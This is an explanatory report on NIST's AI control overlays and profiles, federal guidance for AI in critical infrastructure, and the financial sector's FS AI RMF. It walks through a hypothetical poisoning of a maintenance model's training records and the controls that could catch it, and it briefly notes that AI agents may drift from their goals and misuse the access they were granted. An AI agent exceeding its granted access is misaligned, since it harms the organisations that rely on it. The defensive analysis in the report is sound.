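In the third step, NIST matches attacks and mitigations to controls in SP 800-53, sets aside those an organisation should already have, and tailors the rest to the use case. Finally, it looks for gaps, which could lead to new controls if nothing in the catalogue fits. In January, NIST had yet to do this last step for predictive AI.

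How much an overlay must cover depends heavily on what NIST assumes an organisation already does. In the January outline, NIST assumes that the AI system is of moderate impact and that the organisation has put the moderate baseline in place. It asked workshop participants whether this was a good starting point. By the April session, NIST had dropped this assumption from its description of the method and assumed only that organisations had selected controls for their IT and knew the catalogue or had used it. This makes the overlays more realistic for private companies, many of which have never adopted a federal baseline. But the overlays may need more controls, because they can no longer leave out the ones in the baseline.

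### Tailoring one control

RA-05, "Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning", is an example of how NIST adapts a control. The catalogue version requires an organisation to scan its systems for known weaknesses but leaves the frequency blank. The control is in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that follows it already scans its ordinary computers.

In the outline, NIST marks RA-05 as applying continuously, through the training, deployment and maintenance of a model. It notes that an organisation can build on its existing scanning tools. It also specifies the scan timing, which the control leaves blank. The organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline that feeds it, and at intervals it sets based on its own risk assessment.

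NIST also advises organisations to consider how to scan the parts of a system that are different for predictive AI: machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, computing resources that vary over time, and the files that make up a model. The entry ends with codes for the relevant attacks in the taxonomy, so readers can look up why the control is included.

This would help the utility. A scanner set up for office computers may overlook the library that loads the pump model, and a scan done in January is of little use once the supplier replaces the model in March. But NIST does not define a "significant" change. If the supplier retrains the model every month on new repair records, the utility has to decide whether each update requires a new scan. NIST also leaves the interval between routine scans to the utility.

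NIST tailors the other ten worked controls even more lightly, adding only discussion, while RA-05 also has a suggested value for a blank. NIST doesn't change the wording of the requirement in any of the 11. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so for those the overlay gives organisations something new to implement. For the five that come from the baseline, NIST adds only explanatory text, apart from the scanning schedule in RA-05, and an organisation that ignored the text might still pass an assessment. This could improve, because the outline is only a sample and NIST plans to allow changes of wording in the finished overlays.

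### The timetable and what NIST has published

In May 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, gave dates for both projects at a conference. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* reported the dates and noted that the profile still needed agency approval. NIST had already missed earlier dates for the overlays. After publishing its August 2025 concept paper, it hoped to issue the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October.

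| When NIST gave the date | Plan | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026 | An annotated outline in January 2026, but no draft |
| January 2026 | Drafts of IR 8605 and volume A by the end of June 2026 | Neither listed |
| May 2026 | Next draft of the Cyber AI Profile in the summer | Still reviewing comments in mid-November |
| May 2026 | Draft overlay for predictive AI in the summer | Not listed |
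| May 2026 | Draft overlay for agents in late summer or early autumn | Not listed |
| May 2026 | Final guidance by 2027 | Still possible, but every draft is late |

The last column is based on the two project pages. NIST's page for the profile, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only the concept paper and the January outline.

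In the meantime, NIST published the workshop report and a new draft of the attack taxonomy that the overlays are based on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) updates the 2025 edition, and NIST has added a separate index of attacks on agents. The January outline cites attacks by their codes in the 2025 edition, so NIST will need to check those references before it issues the overlays.

The Cyber AI Profile is currently a preliminary draft, which in NIST's process comes before the "initial public draft". NIST plans to follow that with a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. Security teams can use the preliminary draft for ideas, but it would be unwise to write its priority ratings into a contract or policy, since NIST may change or drop them.

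### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model later makes mistakes. It is hard for security teams to deal with because the attacker does not need to break into the model. There may also be no malicious code to find, since a poisoned record can look just like a real one.

NIST's equipment-maintenance use case is vulnerable to poisoning because repair records become training data. In the earlier example, the utility's eight stations without a standby pump had about 12 faults a year, or 36 over three years. Suppose worn bearings caused 12 of the 36. An attacker who has stolen a technician's password changes "bearing replaced" to "routine inspection" in those 12 work orders. When the supplier next updates the model, the model learns that the vibration of a failing bearing is normal. The attacker has changed only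 12 of perhaps thousands of records, but those 12 were most of the model's training data on this fault at these stations.

If the team starts from the Cyber AI Profile, it will find poisoning under Secure. Megas and colleagues say security staff need to maintain the quality and integrity of data for AI systems, and at the workshop NIST listed poisoning as a challenge in this area, along with data origin and quality. The considerations for PR.AA-01 also help, because the team can trace the 12 changes to a single login if the technicians, the model and the supplier's training software all have separate accounts. PR.AA-01 is a high priority under Thwart, which is a reason to deal with stolen passwords early.

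The structure of the Cybersecurity Framework is also useful here because it covers more than prevention. The utility needs to know which records train the model, protect them, watch for changes, respond to an attack and recover from it. People are most likely to get recovery wrong. One of the framework's outcomes is checking that backups are sound before restoring from them. Here, last month's copy of the model may have learned from the same altered records, so the team would have to correct the records first and then retrain.

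None of this settles who should be allowed to edit a closed work order, or how many edits should set off an alarm. For that the team needs controls, and the January outline has several that apply:

- **AC-06, least privilege.** Training software, the running model and monitoring tools should each have an identity that nothing else shares, with service accounts limited to specific datasets. The utility could let the training software read closed work orders without being able to change them.
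- **SI-04(02), automated monitoring.** Tools should track what happens to every dataset used for training, detect attempts at poisoning and alert the right people. The organisation sets the thresholds for an alert.
- **SA-15(01), quality metrics.** The organisation can set an acceptable level of trust in the training data, and should not deploy a model that fails its metrics.
- **CM-04, impact analyses.** When somebody proposes a change to the system, the analysis should include the data pipeline and the effect on the model's behaviour.

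These controls help the team much more than the profile does, but they might not stop the attacker. The attacker has a technician's valid account, so least privilege helps only if technicians cannot edit old work orders. Monitoring would probably catch 12 changes to old records in one evening, but it could miss the same 12 spread over six months. If the utility tests the model on records from the same database, the test data are poisoned too, and the model passes the quality test.

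The utility could fix that last weakness by keeping an unalterable copy of its repair records and testing each new model against it. Three controls seem especially relevant: SR-04, on where components and data come from; SI-07, on detecting unauthorised changes; and SI-10(05), on accepting input only from trusted sources. However, they appear only by name in the outline's list of further candidates, and NIST has yet to publish any tailoring for them.

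A supplier runs the utility's model. The utility can protect its own records, but it cannot inspect the supplier's training software unless the contract allows it. For SA-15(01), NIST assumes that an organisation applies the same quality metrics whether it develops a system or buys it. That is a sensible aim, but a small utility may have trouble persuading a large supplier to agree.

### Risks that are not security risks

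The pump model could fail in the same way without an attacker. If a technician habitually used the wrong code for bearing repairs, the training data would contain the same 12 errors. A data quality test might catch them, but a tool that looks for intruders would not, because the technician is authorised to make those entries.

Megas and colleagues limit their profile to cybersecurity. The overlays cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means keeping information secret, preventing improper changes to it and making sure people can use it when they need it. Both instruments mainly serve Measure 2.7, the AI RMF outcome on security and resilience. They also offer some help with privacy, since the further candidate controls for the predictive overlay include ones on consent and on removing personal details from data.

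In NIST's own hiring example, the system could be secure and still discriminate. If an employer hired few women for technical jobs for 20 years and trains a model on its past hires, the model may learn to give women lower scores. This can happen even when every record is genuine, every account has the right access and nobody has tampered with anything. NIST's discussion of CM-04 mentions that a configuration change can introduce bias, but that would not help here, because the bias was there from the start. None of the 11 worked controls involves comparing how often the model recommends men and women.

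The same goes for a model that is too inaccurate for its task, or one whose decisions the employer cannot explain to a rejected candidate. Security controls also do not settle whether an employer should use AI to screen applicants at all. An organisation needs the rest of the AI RMF for these questions, or a profile of it for that use.

AI agents make the boundary less clear. An agent may drift from its assigned goal and do damage with access the organisation gave it, even if nobody attacks it. Traditional security guidance is mostly about people who misuse access, but limits on access would also reduce the damage from such an agent. In its questions for the May session, NIST gave "goal drifting" as an example of a risk agents might add, so a later draft of the profile may treat it as a security problem.

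## The critical infrastructure profile and federal guidance for operators

Critical infrastructure consists of systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage a country's security, economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, dams, transport, healthcare, banking and food. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists them all. NIST has started work on an AI RMF profile for all 16 sectors, but by early December 2026 it had published only a two-page concept note. Anyone putting AI into a power station or a waterworks therefore still has to rely on other federal guidance.

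### Why errors in operational technology are different

Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as a controller that shuts a valve when a tank is full. The most detailed federal guidance on adding AI to such equipment is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries.

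CISA reserves the word "safety" for physical safety and uses "security" for the protection of information, because AI errors in critical infrastructure can physically harm people. If an AI system at a waterworks misreads a chlorine sensor, people may drink the water before anybody notices, whereas a company that overpays because of a misread invoice can ask for its money back. Even a perfectly secure AI system can cause physical harm, such as by flooding a street.

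Many plants also have older controllers that lack standard data formats and have little computing power to spare, so even getting clean data to a model can be difficult. A two-second delay that is a minor annoyance in a chatbot may be far too long in a system that controls a turbine. Running the model in a supplier's cloud can add to the delay and open a new path for attackers.

CISA is also concerned about AI's effect on plant operators. False alarms distract them and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns, and a system that works well for years can leave them without the manual skills they need when it fails.

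How much this matters depends on where the AI is used. Engineers often describe a plant using the Purdue Model, which runs from sensors and valves at level 0, through local controllers and control rooms, up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A technician reviews a maintenance forecast at level 3 before acting on it, while a bad command at level 1 may move a valve directly.

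### NIST's concept note

Raymond Sheh and Martin Stanley of NIST wrote the concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile". NIST wants the profile to point operators to specific risk management practices and help them tell developers and suppliers what they require of an AI system.

The second aim is more interesting because most operators buy their AI. A water company that cannot redesign a supplier's model can still set requirements in its contract, and it would be in a stronger position if hundreds of other operators asked for the same things in the same words. NIST therefore plans to reconcile the definitions that AI developers, security staff and plant engineers use.

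The profile would cover all the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, unlike the Cyber AI Profile, which is limited to security. NIST also promises to address old equipment, widely spread sites and operators with few resources. It lists four stringent requirements in the sector: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation.

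The note's eight example systems each come with features that could make them more trustworthy. They include:

- AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within guardrails that somebody has tested
- plant monitoring that can resist manipulated inputs, and that operators watch for changes in conditions outside the range where they have verified it
- robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers
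- simulations of data centres that help keep them running in an emergency without overloading fragile local utilities
- systems that predict grid or plant stability by combining learned networks with explicit rules and known physics, with "verifiable performance guarantees"

These are sensible goals, but NIST does not explain how an operator would check whether any of them has been met. Its bulleted list also makes a verifiable guarantee for a learned system look much easier to get than it is.

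The concept note does not select, rank or interpret any AI RMF subcategories, so an operator cannot look up Manage 2.4 (the outcome on switching off a system) and find out what to do. There is no profile yet, so suppliers cannot accurately advertise a product as "aligned with NIST's critical infrastructure profile".

NIST did not give a date for a draft, and none had appeared eight months later. Its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, updated on 30 September, does not mention one. For now, NIST is gathering contributors. The page for the note, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, invites people from every sector and from suppliers to join a mailing list and a planned Slack channel. NIST wants to hear about current uses, existing rules that make little sense when applied to AI, and points that confuse people.

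### The Homeland Security documents of 2024

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators earlier, in April 2024, under Executive Order 14110. They are closer to a profile than anything else the federal government has published for these sectors. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* describes how DHS based its advice on the AI RMF's four functions and adapted each to infrastructure. Under Govern, for example, operators should take ownership of safety and security outcomes, and under Map they should understand the context in which they use each system.

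DHS sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or implementation. The last category matters most for safety because it covers damage that an AI system does without an attacker.

The guidelines also describe how operators were using AI at the time. Federal agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses. Predictive AI was the most common type, and operators used AI mainly for work that was already partly automated. They used it less for forecasting, optimisation and simulation, where outputs are more uncertain. But the agencies collected this information in January 2024, so it is a poor guide to practice nearly three years later.

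In November 2024 DHS added a *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that the framework divides voluntary responsibilities among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. The idea came from the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to HSDL's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The AI RMF's functions leave open who should monitor a developer's model when a utility runs it on a cloud company's servers, and all three can reasonably assume that somebody else is doing so. The DHS framework helps with this question because it organises its advice by who does the work instead of by function, though this also makes it less like a profile.

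### What the auditors found

Order 14110 also required the federal agencies responsible for the 16 sectors to assess the risks of AI in each. GAO reviewed all 17 assessments (one covered elections, a subsector) against six basic activities.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully, out of 17 | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two left out details such as sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
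| Identify potential risks | 0 | Only one estimated how likely a risk was |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured likelihood and impact together |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did not address this |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | Seven did so partly, ten not at all |

The agencies could list possible risks and mitigations, but they could not say which risks to address first. This is a serious gap for anyone writing a profile, because nearly every failure in critical infrastructure has a high impact, and ranking by impact alone puts almost all of them at the top.

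The agencies had some excuse, because they had only 90 days and little historical data, and most had followed a DHS template that did not include likelihood. DHS then drew on these assessments for its April guidelines. GAO recommended that DHS fix the template and its guidance quickly, and DHS agreed and promised additional guidance by the end of March 2025.

As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027, two years late. DHS attributed the delay to a pause in carrying out National Security Memorandum 22, the Biden administration's policy on infrastructure security, while the government reviews federal preparedness.

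### CISA's guidance for operational technology

CISA and its partners published their guidance in December 2025, under the Trump administration. They take their definition of risk from the AI RMF and advise operators who decide to use AI to consult risk frameworks such as NIST's. The rest of the guidance follows their own four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in operational technology (OT), set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

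CISA's advice is more concrete than NIST's note. It tells operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they go ahead with AI, they should test it on equipment that is not running the real plant, and prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system permanent access to it. CISA also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may give operators plausible but false information.

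One worked example is weaker. It describes an organisation considering AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with success measured by a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would be worse, but the example sets no limit on missed failures, so an operator who copied it would have no measure of safety.

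### Which guidance still applies

None of these documents was binding on operators. CISA states that its guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal obligations, so a utility's ordinary safety and reliability rules apply whether or not it uses AI.

CISA's guidance is current, but the status of the two DHS documents is less clear. Order 14110, which called for the April guidelines, was revoked in January 2025, though voluntary advice does not lapse automatically when an order does. The November framework came from a board's recommendations, but the law firm Alston & Bird describes it as a complement to earlier policies that included Order 14110. Operators can still use both documents for ideas, but would be unwise to cite either as the present government's policy. The revocation also ended the order's requirement for annual sector assessments, just before the second round was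 due.

### An AI system that adjusts load on a power grid

The pump monitor in the earlier example only gave warnings, whereas a system that adjusts electrical load acts on the grid directly. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that utilities already use AI to balance load and spot odd behaviour on the grid.

Suppose a power line serving part of a city can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). The utility can delay up to 15 MW of car charging and water heating, and it uses a learned model to control the timing. At nine o'clock on a normal evening, the line carries about 80 MW, and the model releases the full 15 MW of delayed demand, bringing the total to about 95 MW.

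One evening a storm knocks out a neighbouring line and engineers reroute its customers to this one, which now carries 92 MW. The model's training data doesn't include this arrangement. At nine o'clock the model releases 15 MW as usual, the load rises to 107 MW, and protective equipment disconnects the line. Engineers then have to reroute the power through lines already strained by the storm.

A learned model can meet NIST's demand for deterministic behaviour in a narrow sense. If the utility freezes the model and removes any random element from its output, the same readings will produce the same command every time. But that would not have helped here, because the model would overload the line every time it received that evening's readings.

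The utility needs to know in advance that no combination of readings can produce a dangerous command. Engineers can check this for a conventional controller by going through its rules. They generally can't do so for a large learned model, because they cannot list how it will respond to every situation unlike its training data. Researchers can sometimes prove limits on what a small neural network will do, but the proof holds only under the conditions they assumed, which may not hold in a storm.

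In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make a similar point about AI in infrastructure generally. They argue that AI systems built to handle statistically describable uncertainty struggle when failures cascade beyond the assumptions used in training. They propose limiting the AI's autonomy with four modes of human oversight, matched to sectors by task complexity, risk level and the severity of consequences.

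For the grid, the utility can guarantee the load limit outside the model with a simple limiter that adds the proposed release to the measured load and blocks anything that would take the total above 100 MW. With the line at 92 MW, it would allow no more than 8 MW, regardless of the model's output. The limiter needs no information about the storm, but it does need an accurate load reading. If the only sensor is stuck at 80 MW, the limiter will allow the whole 15 MW, so the utility should add a second, independent sensor.

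CISA advises operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, and to make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or manual control. The threshold should not depend on the model's own confidence, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong forecast. The utility could instead compare the forecast with the measured load, and switch when they differ by more than 10 MW for five minutes. Here the gap was 12 MW, so control of the load would have switched away from the model before nine o'clock.

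Switching the model off could cause the accident the utility wants to avoid. If the chargers start up again whenever they lose contact with the model, all 15 MW will come back at once. A satisfactory fallback would hold the delayed demand, then release it 2 MW at a time while the line has spare capacity. It should run on a small controller at the substation that needs neither the model nor an internet connection. A human dispatcher would decide what to do about any demand still waiting, since people need their cars charged by morning.

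CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. A dispatcher has time to check and approve a release planned 15 minutes ahead, but not a response to a fault that develops in seconds. Fixed protective equipment has to handle those faults alone, as it does on grids without AI. The dispatchers should also run the load without the model from time to time, so that they are in practice when they have to do it.

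The AI RMF already points in this direction. Measure 2.6 includes showing that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. A good infrastructure profile would explain what that means for equipment that cannot just stop, and how to write it into a contract. For this utility, NIST's four stringent requirements might become:

| Requirement | What the utility could ask of the supplier | How to check it |
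|---|---|---|
| Deterministic behaviour | The model does not change without the utility's approval, and the limiter blocks any command that would take the line above 100 MW | Replay old readings, and send the limiter deliberately dangerous commands |
| Explainability | The system logs each command with the readings and forecast behind it | Ask an engineer to reconstruct ten decisions from the log |
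| Graceful degradation | If a sensor fails, the system makes smaller changes and alerts the dispatcher | Disconnect sensors on a test system |
| Fail-safe operation | The substation controller takes over within two seconds of losing contact with the model | Cut the connection during a test, with 15 MW on hold |

The figures are illustrative, but terms like these are specific enough for a supplier to accept or refuse, unlike the word "trustworthy". The terms could also include CISA's suggestions that suppliers disclose where they host their models, warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, and leave the operator in control of switching AI features off.

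### Is adoption outrunning the safeguards?

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December, argues that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. It argues that the stakes are higher this time. A failed model at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility might cut off power or water.

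Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies supplying them increasingly need AI, so a failure could weaken the systems required to repair it. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They want operators and governments to act now, because removing a badly designed system from a grid later could be prohibitively expensive.

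Senior security professionals in defence, finance, healthcare, energy and IT report something similar. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a project in which they assessed the problems AI was creating for them. Clinton reports that AI adoption was ahead of governance in all five sectors, even at the most capable organisations. This is evidence of what experienced people see at work, but it doesn't measure how many unsafe systems are running. The project also used AI tools to find common themes across the sectors' reports, which may have made the sectors appear to agree more than they did.

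Clinton concludes that policy based on separate sectors is out of date. There is a good case for a common approach, because the same supplier may sell one model to a water company and a railway, and a power cut affects both.

The case for keeping those requirements voluntary is that there is no settled standard to impose yet. CISA notes that existing international standards for AI mostly suit office IT. A law based on them could make a utility do a lot of paperwork without requiring a tested fallback. NIST can also revise a voluntary profile faster than Congress can amend a statute, and companies may be more open about their problems with an agency that can't fine them.

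A utility's customers bear much of the cost of a blackout, so a utility that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend too little on prevention. Voluntary guidance does not change that incentive. Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to federal and state governments as well as to business. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, has 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration.

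It would be reasonable for NIST to develop the methods in a voluntary profile and for sector regulators to make a few of them compulsory once they have been shown to work. A tested fallback would be a good candidate for a requirement. Regulators would still have to define it sector by sector, because operators can usually make a train safe by stopping it but can't do the same with a power grid.

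## The financial sector's framework of 230 control objectives

Banks had a head start on most sectors in managing AI because they had used statistical models for decades to price loans, catch fraud and estimate losses, and regulators had long expected them to check those models. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) of February 2026 builds on this practice. It places 230 control objectives under NIST's subcategories. Each objective states what a firm's safeguards should achieve, and the firm chooses the safeguards.

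### Model risk management

In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued SR 11-7, their guidance on banks' models. They wanted banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers, keep an inventory of their models, and limit how staff used them. For example, validators would test a scorecard for car loans on loans that the developers had not used to build it, and the mortgage department should not use that scorecard without a new review.

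On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the new approach as more principles-based. Validation still means checking a model's design and data, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it in use. The regulators still want "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. But they now judge a validation by its rigour and care less about where the validators sit in the organisation. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use.

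The new guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of its models leads the bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The most important part of the guidance for AI is a footnote in which the regulators exclude generative AI and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers conventional machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications using past repayments. If a bank replaces that model with a large language model, the guidance stops applying, even though the bank is making the same lending decisions. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies leave the bank to choose suitable controls through its own governance.

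The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) mainly covers generative AI and agents, which it calls "SI" and "agentic SI", including their use in credit decisions. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

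However, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with this document, which contains no enforceable standards. A bank that wants a detailed checklist for generative AI will probably use the FS AI RMF.

### The Cyber Risk Institute and the Treasury

The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, published the FS AI RMF. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), more than 100 financial organisations contributed, from community banks to multinational insurers, and NIST and other public agencies took part. KPMG helped to develop the framework and sells advice on using it, so it is not a neutral source.

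CRI already maintained the financial sector's cybersecurity profile, the CRI Profile, which breaks the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework into "diagnostic statements" that a firm can check itself against. Firms whose failure would do more damage have more statements to answer. The profile has become a common reference for the sector. For example, a set of basic cybersecurity goals on the Treasury's website, U.S. Treasury (2026), comes entirely from the statements for the profile's lowest tier and adds no new obligations. CRI took much the same approach to AI, breaking NIST's outcomes into smaller statements and giving fewer of them to firms that make little use of AI.

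The Treasury released the FS AI RMF on 19 February 2026. CRI's document is dated 9 February, which probably explains why accounts of the release date differ. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the framework as a way to carry out the President's AI Action Plan and to support quicker, wider adoption of AI in finance. A Treasury-led committee of financial regulators worked on the framework with the industry's coordinating council.

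The framework is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026), and the Treasury's release did not make it a regulation. Although it is called a framework, it works as a profile of the AI RMF, with outcomes selected according to how much AI a firm uses.

The Treasury released an AI Lexicon at the same time, with common definitions of AI concepts, capabilities and risks. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* says the lexicon is meant to help legal, technical and business staff communicate consistently. This is useful because the bank regulators' guidance defines a "model" as a method that produces quantitative estimates, while an AI supplier may use the word for a system that writes text. If a contract promises notice of "model changes", the two sides may disagree about whether new hidden instructions to the system count. The OCC's examiner framework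 has a separate lexicon, so a bank should also check which definitions its examiner is using.

### Finding the firm's stage

A firm starts with the AI Adoption Stage Questionnaire, which places it in one of four stages. The questionnaire has statements on six topics: business impact, governance, deployment model, third-party AI, organisational goals, and data sensitivity. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the firm reads the statements for the most advanced stage first and works down, stopping at the first stage where any one of the six statements applies.

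| Stage | Typical use of AI | Control objectives that apply | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | No AI in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | AI does non-critical tasks, does not deal with outsiders and does not handle sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | AI influences some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | AI drives insights or decisions in critical functions, and is in use across the firm | 230 | 37 |

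The number of control objectives rises most at the second stage, from 21 to 126, when a firm moves from almost no AI to a few low-risk tools.

FTI gives the example of an imaginary mid-sized bank with a ChatGPT subscription for all its staff and a chatbot that directs customers to the help desk. FTI thinks Evolving, which adds 67 objectives, is a safer classification for the bank than Minimal. The bank could choose Minimal because neither tool does anything critical, but the chatbot deals with customers, and employees may be pasting loan applications into ChatGPT without telling anybody.

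FTI also found a circular step. To answer the questionnaire, the bank needs to know where it uses AI, but building an inventory of those uses is part of the framework, under Govern 1.6. In practice, the bank has to make a rough inventory first, including any tools staff adopted without permission, and improve it later.

### Following one outcome through the matrix

The stage determines which rows of the Risk and Control Matrix apply. The matrix is the main part of the framework and has 230 rows, one per control objective. Govern has 81 objectives, Map 47, Measure 59 and Manage 43.

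Each control objective has a row with the relevant stages, some implementation guidance, and a risk statement describing what could go wrong. The row also gives the NIST outcome the objective belongs to and the characteristic of trustworthy AI it mainly supports. A firm can reword the risk statement to match the terms it uses for its other risks.

NIST's subcategory Govern 1.1, on legal requirements, is a good example because it applies to every lender. CRI keeps NIST's numbering and adds a digit for each control objective. In the table below, the first four rows paraphrase the framework, and the last three are invented, for a hypothetical lender, to show how the parts fit together.

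| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Function: Govern | The organisation has a culture of managing risk |
| Category: Govern 1 | It has clear, effective policies and procedures for AI risk |
| Subcategory: Govern 1.1 | It understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI |
| Control objective: Govern 1.1.1 | It finds the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply, builds them into its AI policies and operations, and keeps checking compliance as they change |
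| Risk statement (invented) | A credit rule changes, nobody updates the AI system, and the lender rejects applicants unlawfully |
| Control (invented) | A compliance officer reviews rule changes monthly, and the lender cannot release a new version of the system without that officer's approval |
| Evidence (invented) | The dated reviews, and release records showing who approved each version |

Govern 1.1.1 adds a little to NIST's framework. NIST's Playbook already suggests checking that AI policies match existing legal standards. CRI adds contracts and the duty to keep up with changes, but the phrase "integrates applicable laws" is still broad.

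Two other objectives under the same subcategory are easier to check. Govern 1.1.3 covers procedures, including audits and impact assessments, for confirming that AI systems comply with the law. Govern 1.1.6 covers how long the organisation keeps data. An auditor can ask to see last year's impact assessment or the schedule for deleting data.

The framework's 230 items are control objectives, which are less specific than controls, though Illinois Lawyer Now and many other summaries call them all "controls". A firm that wants example controls needs the framework's two other documents.

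The guidebook contains the questionnaire, instructions for using the matrix, a glossary and a list of references. One of those references is out of date. KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the framework's sources, but regulators withdrew it two months after the Treasury released the framework. Firms should use the 2026 guidance wherever the framework refers to SR 11-7.

The Control Objective Reference Guide, which runs to more than 400 pages, gives five example controls and four examples of "effective evidence" for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence in all. KPMG notes that the examples are illustrative and do not guarantee that a firm will satisfy a regulator or an auditor. Firms should also weigh the value of any evidence against the cost of producing it.

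### A lender that buys a general-purpose model

Model validation and the framework are both hardest to apply when a firm buys a general-purpose model and uses it to decide who gets credit.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year from small businesses. It rates them with a scorecard that adds up points for income, debts and payment history. It now wants to send each application, with bank statements and a business plan, to a supplier's large language model, which would return a risk rating and a short explanation.

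The lender's staff know how to validate the old scorecard. They can read the formula and ask why each factor is there. If the scorecard predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers will default, they expect about 200 defaults. If 350 default, the scorecard needs to be revised.

This does not work for the new model, starting with the review of its design, because the supplier might not disclose what data it used or how it trained the model. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* warns that most organisations will get large language models from others, with little or no way to determine the risks of running them. Under the bank regulators' guidance on suppliers, the lender should learn about a bought model's design and development data, but a supplier of general-purpose models can refuse to share this information, and the guidance does not cover generative models.

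The model may also give different answers to the same application. Capgemini's *Model Risk Management* (2025) identifies this as a problem for traditional validation, which relies on consistent results. To measure it, the lender could have the model rate 500 old applications five times each. If 40 of them get ratings on both sides of the approval line, the decision depends partly on chance for 8% of those applicants. The lender could send such cases to a human underwriter, but this would not catch applications for which the model gives the same wrong answer all five times.

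The standard remedy, testing the model on past loans, can also mislead. For example, a business that borrowed in 2023 may have gone bankrupt in 2024 and appeared in the local news. If the supplier trained the model on that news in 2025, the model may "predict" a bankruptcy that was already in its training data. The lender would then overestimate how well the model can judge new applicants.

The lender could avoid this by testing only on new loans, but it might have to wait a year or more to see who defaults. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, and the results would apply to a version no longer in use.

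The explanations are also a problem, because US credit law entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. With a scorecard, the lender can calculate which factors lowered an applicant's score the most. But a language model can write a plausible paragraph about weak cash flow even when something else in the documents, such as the owner's address, lowered the rating. Capgemini points out that checking the accuracy and relevance of generated text requires different techniques from checking predictions.

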